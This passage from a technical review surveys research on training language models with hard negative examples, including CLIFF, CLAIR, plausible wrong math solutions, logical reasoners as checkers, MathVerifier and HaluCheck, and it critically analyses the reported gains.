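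This rule matched the annotators' labels fairly well on XSum, with an F1 score of 74 out of 100. F1 combines the share of errors the rule catches with the share of its flags that are correct. On CNN/Daily Mail the rule scored only 40, so many of the negatives there may have been acceptable summaries.

The training combined the supervised loss with an InfoNCE loss on averaged hidden states. The positives were the dataset's own summary and, where possible, a hard positive made by translating that summary into German and back. The temperature was 1, which makes the loss fairly insensitive to how hard a negative is. It pushes only 2.2 times as strongly on a negative with similarity 0.9 as on one with similarity 0.1.

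The table gives the results for BART on XSum. QuestEval generates questions from both the article and the summary and measures how well each text answers the questions from the other. FactCC is a classifier trained to predict whether the article supports the summary. The middle column gives the results of unlikelihood training with the same negatives.

| Negatives | QuestEval, contrastive | QuestEval, unlikelihood | FactCC, contrastive |
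|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised only) | 33.09 | 33.09 | 23.92 |
| Other summaries in the batch | 33.18 | – | 24.88 |
| Swapped names | 33.30 | 32.90 | 25.67 |
| Refilled names | 33.32 | 33.21 | 25.73 |
| Refilled relations | 33.35 | 33.18 | 25.69 |
| Regenerated from before a name | 33.15 | 32.41 | 24.64 |
| Regenerated from before a relation | 33.22 | 30.86 | 25.39 |
| Low-confidence summaries | 33.35 | 32.01 | 25.47 |

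The contrastive scores are so close that they give little basis for ranking the methods. Low-confidence summaries and refilled relations tie at 33.35, a small but statistically significant gain of 0.26 over supervised training.

Under unlikelihood training, the differences between kinds of negatives were larger and their order changed. Low-confidence summaries lowered the score by more than one point and regenerated relations lowered it by more than two, while refilled spans still helped slightly. One possible reason is that an edited summary keeps most of the reference's words, so the supervised loss on the reference can restore the probability they lose to the penalty. A regenerated or freely written summary has its own wording, much of it harmless, and nothing in the data restores its probability.

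The best kind of negative also depended on the dataset. With PEGASUS on XSum, low-confidence summaries again gave the best contrastive result, raising QuestEval from 32.50 to 33.21. On CNN/Daily Mail they gave the worst contrastive result (50.85, against 51.03 for other summaries in the batch and 50.21 for supervised training), perhaps because so many of them were mislabelled. BART generated these summaries even when PEGASUS was the model being trained, so the negatives did not have to be the trained model's own mistakes to help on XSum. Adding a second type of negative to the low-confidence summaries helped a little, and the best combination scored 33.40 for BART on XSum.

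Human judges saw a clearer difference. Three judges compared each model's summaries of 100 XSum articles with those of the supervised model. They rated the model trained on low-confidence summaries more factual in 31.3% of cases, less factual in 7.0%, and tied in the rest. For the model trained on other summaries in the batch, the figures were 21.7% and 10.3%, so the choice of negatives mattered. On CNN/Daily Mail the choice made almost no difference (20.0% and 2.3% with low-confidence summaries, 20.7% and 2.3% with the batch). The gain on XSum came with a small loss of informativeness, as the judges rated the summaries less informative in 13.0% of cases and more informative in 8.7%.

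An automatic checker can greatly overstate how much a method improves factuality. One baseline uses no negatives and picks the supervised model's candidate summary with the highest FactCC score. This raised FactCC from 23.92 to 38.45, while QuestEval slipped to 32.95. Cao and Wang found that the method could pick candidates with peculiar words that scored high without being more factual. Their judges still rated its summaries more factual in 23.7% of cases and less factual in 4.7%, so reranking probably helped, but far less than the 14.5-point FactCC gain suggests. Training on low-confidence summaries raised FactCC by only 1.6 points but got better ratings from the judges. On XSum, FactCC had almost no correlation with the share of wrong words in a summary (−0.02, compared with −0.43 for QuestEval).

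XSum's reference summaries, which serve as the positive examples, are often unfaithful too. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier annotation of 500 of them, in which only 23.1% were faithful to their articles and 73.1% contained material from outside them. Many of the positives in CLIFF therefore probably had the same fault as the negatives, which may partly explain why the gain was small. Cleaning the data did not help on QuestEval, however, where a model that other researchers had fine-tuned only on summaries without detected errors scored 32.25, below the ordinary supervised model.

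### CLAIR

One can also start from a wrong answer and correct it, the reverse of asking for one deliberate error. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) do this in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* with a method called CLAIR. The model being trained, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answers a prompt, and a stronger model, GPT-4-turbo, improves the answer while changing as little as possible. The revision becomes the chosen output and the original the rejected one.

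In one example, the trained model miscounts the Paris restaurants in a table of five as two, and the revision corrects the count to three. But the prompt also includes an instruction to give a clearer and more engaging answer, and the revision adds a remark about Paris as a culinary capital. Training on this pair therefore teaches some style along with the arithmetic.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues compared these pairs with three other sets built from the same 32,000 prompts. In the "on-policy" set, the model being trained writes two answers and GPT-4-turbo judges which is better. In the "off-policy" set, other models write both answers. In the last set, the rejected answer comes from the model being trained, and GPT-4-turbo writes the chosen answer without seeing it. The table shows how similar the two answers in a pair are, and the best gain on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of 988 hard questions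 on which the model scored 41.45% before training.

| Pairs | Shared tokens | Characters to edit | Gain with DPO | Gain with the best loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised (CLAIR) | 43% | 1,108 | +0.55 | +7.65 |
| Judged, on-policy | 39% | 1,258 | +4.00 | +4.65 |
| Judged, off-policy | 18% | 1,203 | +1.10 | +2.70 |
| Stronger model from scratch | 24% | 1,607 | −5.00 | +2.45 |

Shared tokens are the tokens that occur in both answers, given as a percentage of those that occur in either. The revised pairs are the most similar of the four, at 43%, but only slightly more so than two independent answers from the same model. Arden's positive and hard negative share seven of their eight distinct words, or 88%. CLAIR therefore tests moderately similar pairs and provides little evidence about pairs that differ in a single word.

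For revised pairs the best loss was one that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues designed themselves. They define an output's reward $r(y)$ as $\beta$ times the change in its log-probability since training began. DPO constrains only the gap between the two rewards, while anchored preference optimization (APO) also fixes the direction in which each should move. One version, APO-zero, uses

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma(r(y_w)) + \sigma(r(y_l)),$$

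which pushes the chosen output up and the rejected output down. Another, APO-down, uses

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma(r(y_w)) - \sigma(r(y_w) - r(y_l)),$$

which pushes the chosen output down while widening the gap, so the rejected output has to fall further. Lowering the chosen output makes sense if the trained model can already write something better. In the off-policy set, weaker models had written about 80% of the chosen answers, and APO-down did best there. The slope of $\sigma$ is 0.25 at a reward of 0 and about 0.018 at 4 or −4, so each push in APO-zero fades once its output's probability has moved far from where it began.

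The gain of 7.65 from revised pairs came from training with APO-zero. With plain DPO, revised pairs gave almost no gain, and on-policy judged pairs did much better. On a second set of MixEval-Hard questions, the two kinds of pairs gave similar gains with DPO (5.05 for revised, 5.20 for judged) and with APO-zero (5.95 and 5.35). On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares answers and the score is corrected for length, the best result came from on-policy judged pairs (+7.63, against +5.08 for revised pairs). The MixEval-Hard gains are inflated because each comes from the best of 18 checkpoints, chosen by its score on the benchmark itself. Averaged over the checkpoints, training on revised pairs raised the score on the first set of questions by 2.93 with APO-zero and lowered it by 1.68 with DPO.

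CLAIR gives stronger evidence that an uncontrolled contrast does harm than that revised pairs are generally better than judged ones, which it doesn't establish. GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen answers in both the revised and the from-scratch pairs, yet DPO on the from-scratch pairs lowered the score by 5 points. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone raised it by 2.45, so the harm came from comparing them with rejected answers that differed in many ways at once. But a revision also keeps much of the trained model's own phrasing, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of similarity within the pair from the effect of familiarity to the model.

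The revised pairs also show the effect of the reference model described earlier. Training made the chosen answers more likely relative to the rejected ones, as the loss required, but the rejected answers were still more likely overall.

### Training a model to be plausibly wrong

For problems with a single correct answer, negatives usually come from rejection sampling, in which a model writes many solutions and a program labels those with a wrong final answer as negatives. Many of these contain obvious mistakes. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model to make mistakes that are hard to spot, and called its outputs Plausible Negative Samples.

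They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained it with GRPO. Reinforcement learning for mathematics normally rewards a right final answer. Here the reward for a solution $y$ is reversed:

$$r(y) = \begin{cases} 1 + \lambda_r\, r_{\text{rm}}(y) + \lambda_c\, r_{\text{cot}}(y) & \text{if it is well formed and its answer is wrong,} \\ \lambda_c\, r_{\text{cot}}(y) & \text{if it is well formed and its answer is right,} \\ -1 & \text{if it is badly formed.} \end{cases}$$

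The accuracy check compares the final answer with the known one to determine which of the first two cases applies. As long as $\lambda_c$ is below 1, any well-formed wrong solution scores higher than any right one.

The format check rejects outputs with no readable answer, which is the easiest way to be wrong. Its five rules require a marked-off reasoning section, text after it and a final answer in a box. A language model also checks that the solution contains verifiable derivations.

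The score $r_{\text{rm}}$ rewards plausibility. It comes from a 4-billion-parameter reward model that Di and colleagues trained to score right solutions above wrong ones, so the source model gets a bonus for errors that the reward model fails to detect. They clip the raw score to between −3.5 and 3.5, round it to one of eleven levels and rescale it to between 0 and 1. The rounding keeps the source model from gaining reward from tiny changes that only exploit quirks of the reward model.

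The score $r_{\text{cot}}$ is meant to prevent a general decline in writing quality. A language model awards up to three points for each of four criteria: the reasoning is relevant, the conclusion follows from the steps, the output follows the instructions, and the text does not repeat itself or switch languages without reason.

Over many solutions, the reward model scored plausible wrong solutions much closer to right ones than it scored ordinary wrong ones. In one example, it gave 3.34 to a plausible wrong solution, 3.21 to a right one and −3.13 to an ordinary wrong one. Because the source model was trained partly to raise these scores, they are weaker evidence of plausibility than they would otherwise be. In a separate analysis, another language model classified the errors and found that ordinary wrong solutions mostly contained faulty logic, while plausible ones mostly applied a wrong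 fact, theorem or definition within otherwise coherent reasoning.

Di and colleagues tested the negatives on models that had already gone through ordinary reinforcement learning. They used each model's own right solutions as chosen outputs, the plausible wrong ones as rejected outputs, and DPO as the loss. The table gives the mean score on seven benchmarks, five in mathematics and two in science questions. (It uses plain means of the published scores, because the printed averages divide the sum of seven scores by eight.)

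| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction-tuned model | 40.32 | 33.15 | 22.52 |
| Reinforcement learning (RL) | 45.06 | 36.73 | 28.03 |
| RL, then supervised training on wrong solutions | 43.27 | 36.44 | 26.77 |
| RL, then DPO with ordinary wrong solutions | 44.41 | 32.32 | 27.44 |
| RL, then DPO with negatives from a source model trained on a language-model judge's ratings | 44.21 | 36.55 | 25.67 |
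| RL, then DPO with plausible negatives | 45.59 | 37.36 | 28.31 |

All three alternatives left each model with a lower average score than the reinforcement-learning model it started from. On the 3B model, DPO with ordinary wrong solutions undid the whole benefit of reinforcement learning. The plausible negatives helped all three models, but by only 0.52, 0.63 and 0.28 points. Di and colleagues report an improvement of 2.03 points over "RL-trained models", but in their averages that figure matches the gap to the 7B model with supervised training on wrong solutions.

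Even the half-point gain on the 7B model is uneven. It comes mainly from ARC, a science test (85.67 to 90.44), and the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition (11.00 to 14.67), while three of the seven scores fell. With ten attempts at each of 30 problems, the AIME gain means 44 correct attempts instead of 33. It is safer to conclude that ordinary negatives hurt performance here and plausible ones mostly did not.

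A further experiment removed parts of the reward and trained the original 7B model on the resulting negatives. The model's mathematics average was 33.28 before this training and 34.53 after training with the full method. It fell to 32.32 without the reward-model score and to 31.54 without the format check, both below the starting average. The worst result, 26.99, came from removing the accuracy check, which let correct solutions in among the rejected ones. These false negatives lowered the average by 6.29 points from its starting value, while the full method raised it by 1.25.

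### How hard is too hard?

A loss like DPO keeps a high weight on pairs that the model cannot separate, so training on a set of very hard pairs might focus mostly on distinctions that the model is unable to learn. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, looked for this effect in ordinary preference data. They split a dataset in half, trained a model with DPO on one half and computed its loss on each pair in the other. They repeated this with three random splits, ranked the pairs by average loss and called those with a high loss difficult. The ranking correlated at 0.92 to 0.93 with the order in which models learned to separate the pairs.

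In experiments with two datasets, four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters all did better when trained on the easiest 50% or 60% of the pairs than when trained on all of them. On the larger dataset, UltraFeedback, including the difficult pairs lowered the win rate against GPT-4-turbo's answers by 9.4%. Sorting the easy pairs by difficulty instead of shuffling them made little difference, so the benefit came from leaving out the difficult ones.

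On AlpacaEval 2, training on the easier half of UltraFeedback raised a Mistral 7B model's win rate from 12.5% with ordinary DPO to 28.9%, and a Llama 8B model's from 15.5% to 25.3%. Part of the improvement comes from longer answers, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge the method favours. After correcting for length, the gains are 12.0 and 6.7 points.

Wrong labels could explain this, since mislabelled pairs also have a high loss. Gao and colleagues tested this by swapping the chosen and rejected outputs in the most difficult 40% of the pairs. This did not help, so they concluded that the pairs were mostly correct but too hard for the model. The test rules out that most of the labels were backwards, but not that many were arbitrary, because if half were wrong, swapping them all would still leave half wrong. The harm was also greater on UltraFeedback, which is known to contain mislabelled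 pairs, than on the other, cleaner dataset.

These pairs were not hard negatives in the sense of near misses. Two essays that share almost no sentences can be hard to rank because neither is clearly better, and a near miss can be easy to rank if the model has already learned the fact that separates it from the correct output. The result therefore doesn't establish a limit on how similar a positive and a negative should be.

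It does suggest that the limit on difficulty depends on the model. When Qwen2.5 models were trained on the cleaner dataset, the 3B model did best with the easiest 64% of pairs and the 14B model with the easiest 81%. With the plausible negatives of Di and colleagues, the 3B model gained about as much as the 7B model, though gains that small could hide a similar pattern. Gao and colleagues found that ordering a 7B model's training data by loss helped less when the losses came from 3B models than when they came from 7B models.

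## What do automatic reasoners and checkers add, and what do they get wrong?

Training on wrong outputs only works if the outputs labelled wrong are in fact wrong, as Di and colleagues found when they stopped checking final answers. Tens of thousands of pairs are too many to check by hand, so dataset builders use automatic checkers. The most rigorous kind is a reasoner, a program that works out what follows from stated facts and rules.

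### Entailed, contradicted and undetermined

Premises entail a statement if the statement is true in every situation where the premises are true. They contradict the statement if it is false in every such situation. If the statement is true in some of these situations and false in others, the premises leave it undetermined.

Many reasoners can tell whether a set of statements contains a contradiction, which is enough to determine whether premises entail a statement, contradict it, or leave it undetermined. In *When Corrective Hints Hurt*, Qi, Xu and Li (2026) run the reasoner twice, once with the candidate statement added to the premises and once with its negation added. If only the negation causes a contradiction, the premises entail the statement. If only the statement does, the premises contradict it. If neither does, the statement is undetermined. If both do, the premises were already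 inconsistent and the test gives no verdict.

The Arden premises look like this in logic:

$$\forall x\,\bigl(\text{Clinic}(x) \wedge \text{InRegion}(x) \rightarrow \text{Pharmacy}(x)\bigr), \qquad \neg\,\text{Pharmacy}(\text{Arden}).$$

The first formula reads "for every x, if x is a clinic and x is in the region, then x has a pharmacy", and the second reads "Arden has no pharmacy". The table shows the test result for each of the five outputs from the original example.

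| Candidate | With the candidate added | With its negation added | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Arden is not a clinic in the region." | Consistent | Contradiction | Entailed |
| "Arden is a clinic in the region." | Contradiction | Consistent | Contradicted |
| "Arden is not a clinic." | Consistent | Consistent | Undetermined |
| "Arden cannot be one of the region's clinics." | Consistent | Contradiction | Entailed |
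| "Tulips flower in spring." | Consistent | Consistent | Undetermined |

The reasoner accepts the hard positive in the fourth row and detects that "Arden is not a clinic" doesn't follow. But it puts that sentence in the same group as the one about tulips. A reasoner doesn't measure how closely a wrong statement resembles a right one, so the builder needs another way to pick out the hard negatives.

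### Errors in translation

These verdicts are certain for the formulas, but the model writes English, which must first be translated into formulas. If a language model does the translation, it might drop "in the region" from the first premise. The formula would then mean that every clinic anywhere has a pharmacy, so "Arden is not a clinic" would come out as entailed and a hard negative would become a positive. Or it might translate "one of the region's clinics" as a new property, RegionalClinic, with no rule connecting it to Clinic and InRegion. The hard positive would then come out as undetermined, and a builder who rejected it would create a false negative. The reasoner gives no warning in either case, because it reasons correctly from the formulas it receives.

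The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar failure. The premises are that a person who reads a book gains knowledge and that Harry read *Walden*. Asked whether Harry gains knowledge, the solver returns "uncertain", because the translation left out that Harry is a person and *Walden* is a book. A human reader supplies both facts without noticing. The survey also mentions that GPT-3.5 sometimes left brackets incomplete. That error does less damage, because a program can discard a formula that doesn't parse, while a formula with a missing condition still parses.

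A solver can check the translation itself if the correct formula is known. *SAT-RL* (Sun and Meel, 2026) trains a language model to solve puzzles by writing programs for logic solvers. The training puzzles were generated from formulas, so the solver Z3 can compare the model's formula with the original by searching for a situation in which one is true and the other false. If there is none, the two are equivalent and the model earns a reward of 1, the same as for a correct final answer. For the faulty Arden translation, Z3 would find a clinic outside the region with no pharmacy.

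Few real prompts come with a correct formula. Generating the English from logic still requires translation. A language model wrote the English conditions in those puzzles, and it may have got some wrong.

### Why "undetermined" must not become "false"

Under the open-world assumption, a missing fact counts as unknown, while under the closed-world assumption it counts as false. The closed-world assumption suits a complete list, such as a train timetable, but not the Arden premises. The premises don't state that Arden is a clinic, so a closed-world program would label "Arden is a clinic" false. If it then built a pair from that statement and its negation, the chosen output would be "Arden is not a clinic", which is one of the hard negatives.

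An undetermined statement can still be a legitimate rejected output, depending on the prompt. The Arden prompt asks what follows, and "Arden is not a clinic" doesn't follow. If the prompt asked for facts about Arden, rejecting the same sentence could train the model against a fact, because the sentence might well be true.

Knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts such as "Paris is the capital of France", contain almost no false statements to use as negatives. *Ontology Reasoning with Deep Neural Networks* (2018) creates negatives by randomly replacing the subject or object of true facts, because a model trained only on true facts would have learned to call every statement true. This method is fairly safe, since the resulting statements are seldom true. Harder negatives are riskier. *CoDEx* (2020), a benchmark for filling gaps in knowledge graphs, takes its candidate negatives from statements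 that a trained model ranks in its top ten but the graph does not contain. Some of these could be true facts that nobody has entered, so people checked the candidates by hand.

The opposite mistake is to count an undetermined statement as right. *Enhancing Large Language Models through Neuro-Symbolic Integration and Ontological Reasoning* (Magaña Vsevolodovna and Monti, 2025) translates a model's answer into logic and adds it to an ontology, a formal description of a subject's classes and relations. If a reasoner called HermiT finds no contradiction, the answer counts as validated. This is only the first half of the two-part test, so on the Arden premises it would validate "Arden is not a clinic", "Arden is a clinic" and the sentence about tulips. The evaluation used only four statements about engine failures, and the ontology either proved or contradicted each one, so the problem could not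 show up.

Language models can confuse the categories too. Qi and colleagues put 180 questions to GPT-5.4 and compared its answers with a reasoner's. The model got 79 right, and in 99 of its 101 errors it answered "unknown" where the premises implied "no". In a typical case, a customer's only recorded spending is 500 and VIP status requires more than 1,000, but the model answers "unknown" when asked whether the customer is a VIP.

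Giving GPT-5.4 the reasoner's verdict over up to three further rounds raised its accuracy from 43.9% to 97.8%. Adding a correct reminder that missing facts are not negations limited accuracy to 67.2%, below the 81.7% reached by just telling the model it was wrong. All 180 questions came from one template, and three other models did not show the pattern on a smaller set, so it may be specific to GPT-5.4. But anyone who used GPT-5.4 to sort candidate negatives on such questions would label many contradicted statements as undetermined.

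### What other checkers can and cannot detect

Most prompts have no set of formal premises, and builders use other checkers. They differ in how much a pass establishes.

| Checker | What a pass establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoner | The formula follows from the formal premises. | The formula may not mean what the English means. |
| Proof checker | Every step of a formal proof obeys the rules. | The theorem may not express the problem that was asked. |
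| Program tests | The program gives the expected results on the tested inputs. | It may fail on other inputs, or the tests may be wrong. |
| Final-answer matching | The final answer equals the stored one. | The reasoning may be wrong. |
| Entailment model | A trained model estimates that a source text supports the statement. | The estimate may be wrong, with no sign of it. |
| Language-model judge | Another model approves of the output or prefers it. | The judge may be responding to style, or have made the same error. |

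A fail often establishes less than a pass. A proof checker may reject a faulty proof of a true theorem. A correct program fails if the test specifies the wrong result, and a correct final answer fails if the matching program doesn't treat 0.5 and 1/2 as equal. A solver can also run out of time without establishing whether the statement is true or false, and Sun and Meel discard the puzzles on which this happens. The difference matters here because training on negatives relies on the fails as well as the passes, while fine-tuning only on filtered right answers relies just on the passes.

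Even an exact checker may test something narrower than correctness. *Code Consistency Preference Optimization Verification for Language Model Alignment* (2026) replaces human preferences with the results of running code. Its definition of consistent reasoning includes conditions such as defining a variable before using it. A solution can meet that condition and run without error but still answer a different question from the one asked.

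Entailment models and language-model judges have the great advantage of working on ordinary prose, but both can be wrong without warning. *Hard Negative Sample–Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (Lu, Zhu and Yu, 2026) cites evidence that judges favour their own outputs and are influenced by the order and formatting of the answers. A checker's score can also improve far more than quality does, as happened when Cao and Wang reranked summaries with FactCC.

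### Reasoners that build training pairs

Most published systems that combine a language model with a logical reasoner seem to use the reasoner to check outputs, not to build preference pairs. Sun and Meel use a solver to compute rewards, and Magaña Vsevolodovna and Monti use one to produce feedback.

Work on ontologies is more closely related, but mostly concerns embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for comparison. *Do General NLP Embeddings Capture Ontological Reasoning?* (2026) puts part of an ontology into a prompt and has a language model write the hard negatives. In *Towards Ontology-Enhanced Representation Learning for Large Language Models* (2024), the negative is a similar definition of a different concept that is neither an ancestor nor a descendant of the original in the ontology. This restriction prevents an obvious kind of false negative, such as treating a description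 of "disease" as wrong for "infectious disease".

*VeriCoT* (2025) uses logical checks to build preference pairs for a generator. It checks a model's written reasoning step by step for logical consistency. For questions where the reasoning passes, it samples new attempts and keeps those that fail. The passing attempt becomes the chosen output and the failing one the rejected output. Both come from the same model and answer the same question, so they may be fairly similar, but they can still differ in more than one respect.

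DPO on these pairs, after supervised fine-tuning, raised the share of outputs that passed the check by 4.3 points (18.4% relative), which implies a rise from about 23% to 28%. The share that passed and also had the right answer rose by 3.4 points (17.7% relative), so about 82% of passing outputs had the right answer both before and after DPO. These results don't show that the model answered more questions correctly overall, because some outputs that already had the right answer may have started passing the check.

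The check also improved supervised fine-tuning, which uses no negatives. Fine-tuning on reasoning that passed the check gave final answers that were 3% more accurate on average than fine-tuning on randomly selected reasoning.

### Verifier-guided negatives for mathematics

Lu and colleagues combine several weak checkers into one, called MathVerifier, and use it to find near misses among a model's solutions. It compares each solution with a reference solution and produces six error scores.

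| Score | Weight | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 0.25 | The answer differs from the reference answer. |
| Logic | 0.20 | An entailment model finds that a step contradicts an earlier step or the question. |
| Symbols | 0.15 | The algebra program SymPy finds a wrong formula or, less seriously, a slip in arithmetic. |
| Content | 0.15 | The steps differ in meaning from the reference steps. |
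| Structure | 0.15 | Steps are missing or superfluous. |
| Order | 0.10 | The steps come in a different order. |

The weighted sum is the solution's "wrongness". In one example, John buys four notebooks at $3 each with a 10% discount and pays with $20. The wrong solution correctly finds the discounted price of $10.80, but subtracts the original $12 from $20 and gives the change as $8.00. Its error scores are 1.0 for the final answer, 0.41 for logic and at most 0.12 for anything else, so its wrongness is about 0.37.

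The builders started with about 600,000 solutions and removed broken outputs, solutions with almost no errors and solutions that were completely off track, which left about 280,000. They then chose about 10,000 pairs whose negatives had a wrongness between 0.3 and 0.7 and a raised score for structure or logic.

During DPO, pairs got extra weight if the wrongness was high, the model had little confidence in the answer, or the model assigned the text a low probability. This seems inconsistent with the selection, which favours wrong solutions that the model is highly confident in. But the weighting is mild, since a pair with twice the average raw score counts only 1.3 times as much as an average pair.

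The comparison used random pairs from the same pool, labelled only by final answer and weighted equally. All the models have 1.5 billion parameters. GSM8K contains school word problems, and MATH contains harder competition problems.

| Starting model | Benchmark | Before DPO | Random pairs | Selected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | GSM8K | 71.9 | 72.6 | 74.2 |
| | MATH | 55.3 | 54.5 | 57.2 |
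| The same, fine-tuned on mathematics | GSM8K | 76.3 | 77.1 | 80.1 |
| | MATH | 65.2 | 64.1 | 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct | GSM8K | 83.4 | 84.0 | 86.2 |
| | MATH | 76.2 | 75.3 | 77.7 |

The selected pairs scored 1.6 to 3.0 points higher than random ones in all six comparisons. The standard deviation across repeated runs was only 0.3 to 0.7 points, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Random pairs lowered every model's MATH score, much as ordinary wrong solutions lowered the averages in Di and colleagues' experiment. Lu and colleagues blame noisy labels. A solution with the right answer may contain bad reasoning. One slip may also give an otherwise sound solution the wrong answer, and DPO then makes its good steps less likely too.

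The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from using harder negatives, because the selected set also had fewer broken and irrelevant solutions than the random one, and only the selected set used the weights. Removing bad data might account for a good part of the difference.

MathVerifier may also create false negatives. Content, structure and order together make up 40% of the wrongness score, and all three measure distance from one reference solution. A correct solution that uses a different method could rate high on all three and end up with a wrongness near 0.4, well within the range for hard negatives.

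### A curriculum of checked hallucinations

Pandit, Vinod and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching with Lies*, use a checker to order negatives by difficulty. The negatives are deliberately written false answers, or "hallucinations", from two collections of questions, MedHallu and HaluEval. MiniCheck, a trained fact-checking model, estimates how likely it is that the source text supports each answer. A false answer with a high score looks well supported, so it should be hard to detect. The researchers discarded answers that scored below 0.25 and trained Llama models on the rest with DPO, from the easiest to the hardest.

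The resulting models, called HaluCheck, take a question, a source text and an answer, and classify the answer as hallucinated or not. The table compares F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for staged training and for training with randomly selected negatives.

| Model | Negatives | F1 on MedHallu | F1 on HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | Random | 0.528 | 0.446 |
| 1 billion parameters | Staged | 0.664 | 0.611 |
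| 3 billion parameters | Random | 0.694 | 0.631 |
| 3 billion parameters | Staged | 0.759 | 0.753 |

The 1-billion-parameter model's F1 score on MedHallu rose from 0.528 to 0.664, but this is no evidence that it learned to recognise hallucinations. Its accuracy was 52.7% and its precision, the share of flags that are correct, was 51.1%. Together with the F1 score, these figures imply that about half the test answers were hallucinated and that the model flagged about 95% of them, along with nearly as large a share of the right answers. A program that answered "hallucinated" every time would have an F1 score of 0.667 on such a test. The model did slightly worse than that on MedHallu and clearly worse on HaluEval, where its accuracy was 46.8%.

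Training raised the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MedHallu to 78.2%, from 56.6% for the original Llama model. A version trained on ordinary failed answers instead of written hallucinations reached 71.7%, so the kind of negative seems to have mattered. The benefit of staging is less certain, because the comparison with random selection reports only F1, and the staged model's F1 on MedHallu is 0.759 in that comparison but 0.729 in another table.

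A high MiniCheck score may mean that an answer is a subtle falsehood or that it is right. For the 3-billion-parameter model, dropping answers that scored above 0.75 lowered the average F1 on the two benchmarks from 0.756 to 0.712. If many of those answers had been right, dropping them should have helped, so the hardest negatives in this dataset were apparently worth keeping.

Judging a finished answer is a different task from writing one, so none of this shows that HaluCheck writes fewer hallucinations. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) found that the two abilities were less closely correlated in GPT-3.5 than in humans, and *Forward versus Backward* (2026) treats them as separate targets, training on solutions for writing and on verification for judging. HaluCheck could still help a generator indirectly by filtering its outputs or labelling new pairs.

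### The arithmetic of false negatives

A checker used to label pairs must be more accurate than one might expect. If a model writes 1,000 outputs and 300 are wrong, a checker that catches 90% of wrong outputs and rejects 10% of right ones will flag 270 wrong outputs and 70 right ones, so 21% of the 340 flagged outputs are false negatives, meaning right outputs labelled as wrong.

Now suppose training works and only 100 of the next 1,000 outputs are wrong. The same checker flags 90 wrong outputs and 90 right ones, so half the new "negatives" are correct.

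| Wrong outputs per 1,000 | Wrong and flagged | Right but flagged | Share of flagged outputs that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 810 | 10 | 1% |
| 300 | 270 | 70 | 21% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 50 | 45 | 95 | 68% |

Even with the same checker, the labels on rejected outputs become less accurate as the model improves, because there are fewer wrong outputs to catch and more right ones to reject by mistake. Meanwhile, the accepted outputs become cleaner. With 300 wrong outputs, 30 of the 660 accepted ones are wrong (4.5%), and with 100, only 10 of 820 are (1.2%). A builder who checks only the positives would think the data were improving.

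If a tenth of the outputs are wrong and a checker catches 90% of those, it could reject only about 0.5% of the right outputs while keeping false negatives below 5% of everything it rejects.

Selecting for hardness can increase the share of negatives that are mislabelled. Suppose a checker flags 270 of 300 wrong outputs, along with 70 right ones, and the builder keeps only the flagged outputs that most resemble the reference answer. If that keeps all 70 right outputs but only 90 of the wrong ones, 44% of the final set is mislabelled.

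The first row of the table suggests a way around this, which is to ask the source model to insert errors instead of collecting mistakes from a good model. Most of its outputs should then be wrong before any checking, and the same imperfect checker then yields negatives that are correctly labeled 99% of the time.

A language model told to write hard negatives can still produce paraphrases. In *Omnilingual SONAR*, Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) train a model that gives sentences with the same meaning similar vectors in thousands of languages. They asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to write up to five hard negatives per sentence by changing negations, adjectives, names or numbers. The prompt forbids paraphrases, yet the published negatives include "Tonight will not be short" for "Tonight will be long", and "You did not get the archaeologist and the psychologist right" for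 "You got the archaeologist and the psychologist wrong". The prompt allows the model to add a negation and to replace an adjective with its opposite, and it encourages mixing types of change, but making both of these changes restores the original meaning.

Janeiro and colleagues filter the ordinary negatives, which are other sentences from the same training batch. They use an older embedding model to remove any that are too close to the original in meaning. They don't describe a similar filter for the written negatives. Such a filter would be hard to apply because a good hard negative is also supposed to be very close to the original. A similarity threshold strict enough to remove "Tonight will not be short" might also remove "Tonight will not be long".

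A reasoner could separate those two only if it had the right rules. If every night is either long or short, "Tonight will not be short" is equivalent to the original. If a night can also be of medium length, the original entails that sentence but not the reverse. The builder then has to decide whether that difference is large enough to call the sentence wrong.

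## Do wrong examples change generation more than right examples alone?

The gains from wrong examples described so far are small. Cao and Wang's negatives made summaries slightly more faithful, and Di and colleagues' negatives added about half a point to models already trained with reinforcement learning. The most direct test is to train one copy of a model on positives alone and another on both positives and negatives, then compare the text they generate.

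### Toxic paraphrases

In *Contrastive Perplexity for Controlled Generation*, Klein and Nabi (2024) wanted a model to express ideas without insults instead of refusing to discuss them. They had Vicuna-13B, an uncensored language model, paraphrase harmless sentences from the SafeNLP dataset several times each. The ordinary paraphrases became positives, and those it wrote when prompted to paraphrase "in a very toxic way" became negatives. For example, a positive might be something like "Let's rethink this plan", and its negative something like "That's a stupid plan".

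Their loss compares the perplexities of the paraphrases. If $\phi(x)$ is the perplexity of sentence $x$ and $c$ is the average perplexity of the positives $P$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\sum_{x \in P} e^{-|\phi(x)-c|}}{\sum_{x \in P} e^{-|\phi(x)-c|} + \alpha \sum_{x \in N} e^{-|\phi(x)-c|}},$$

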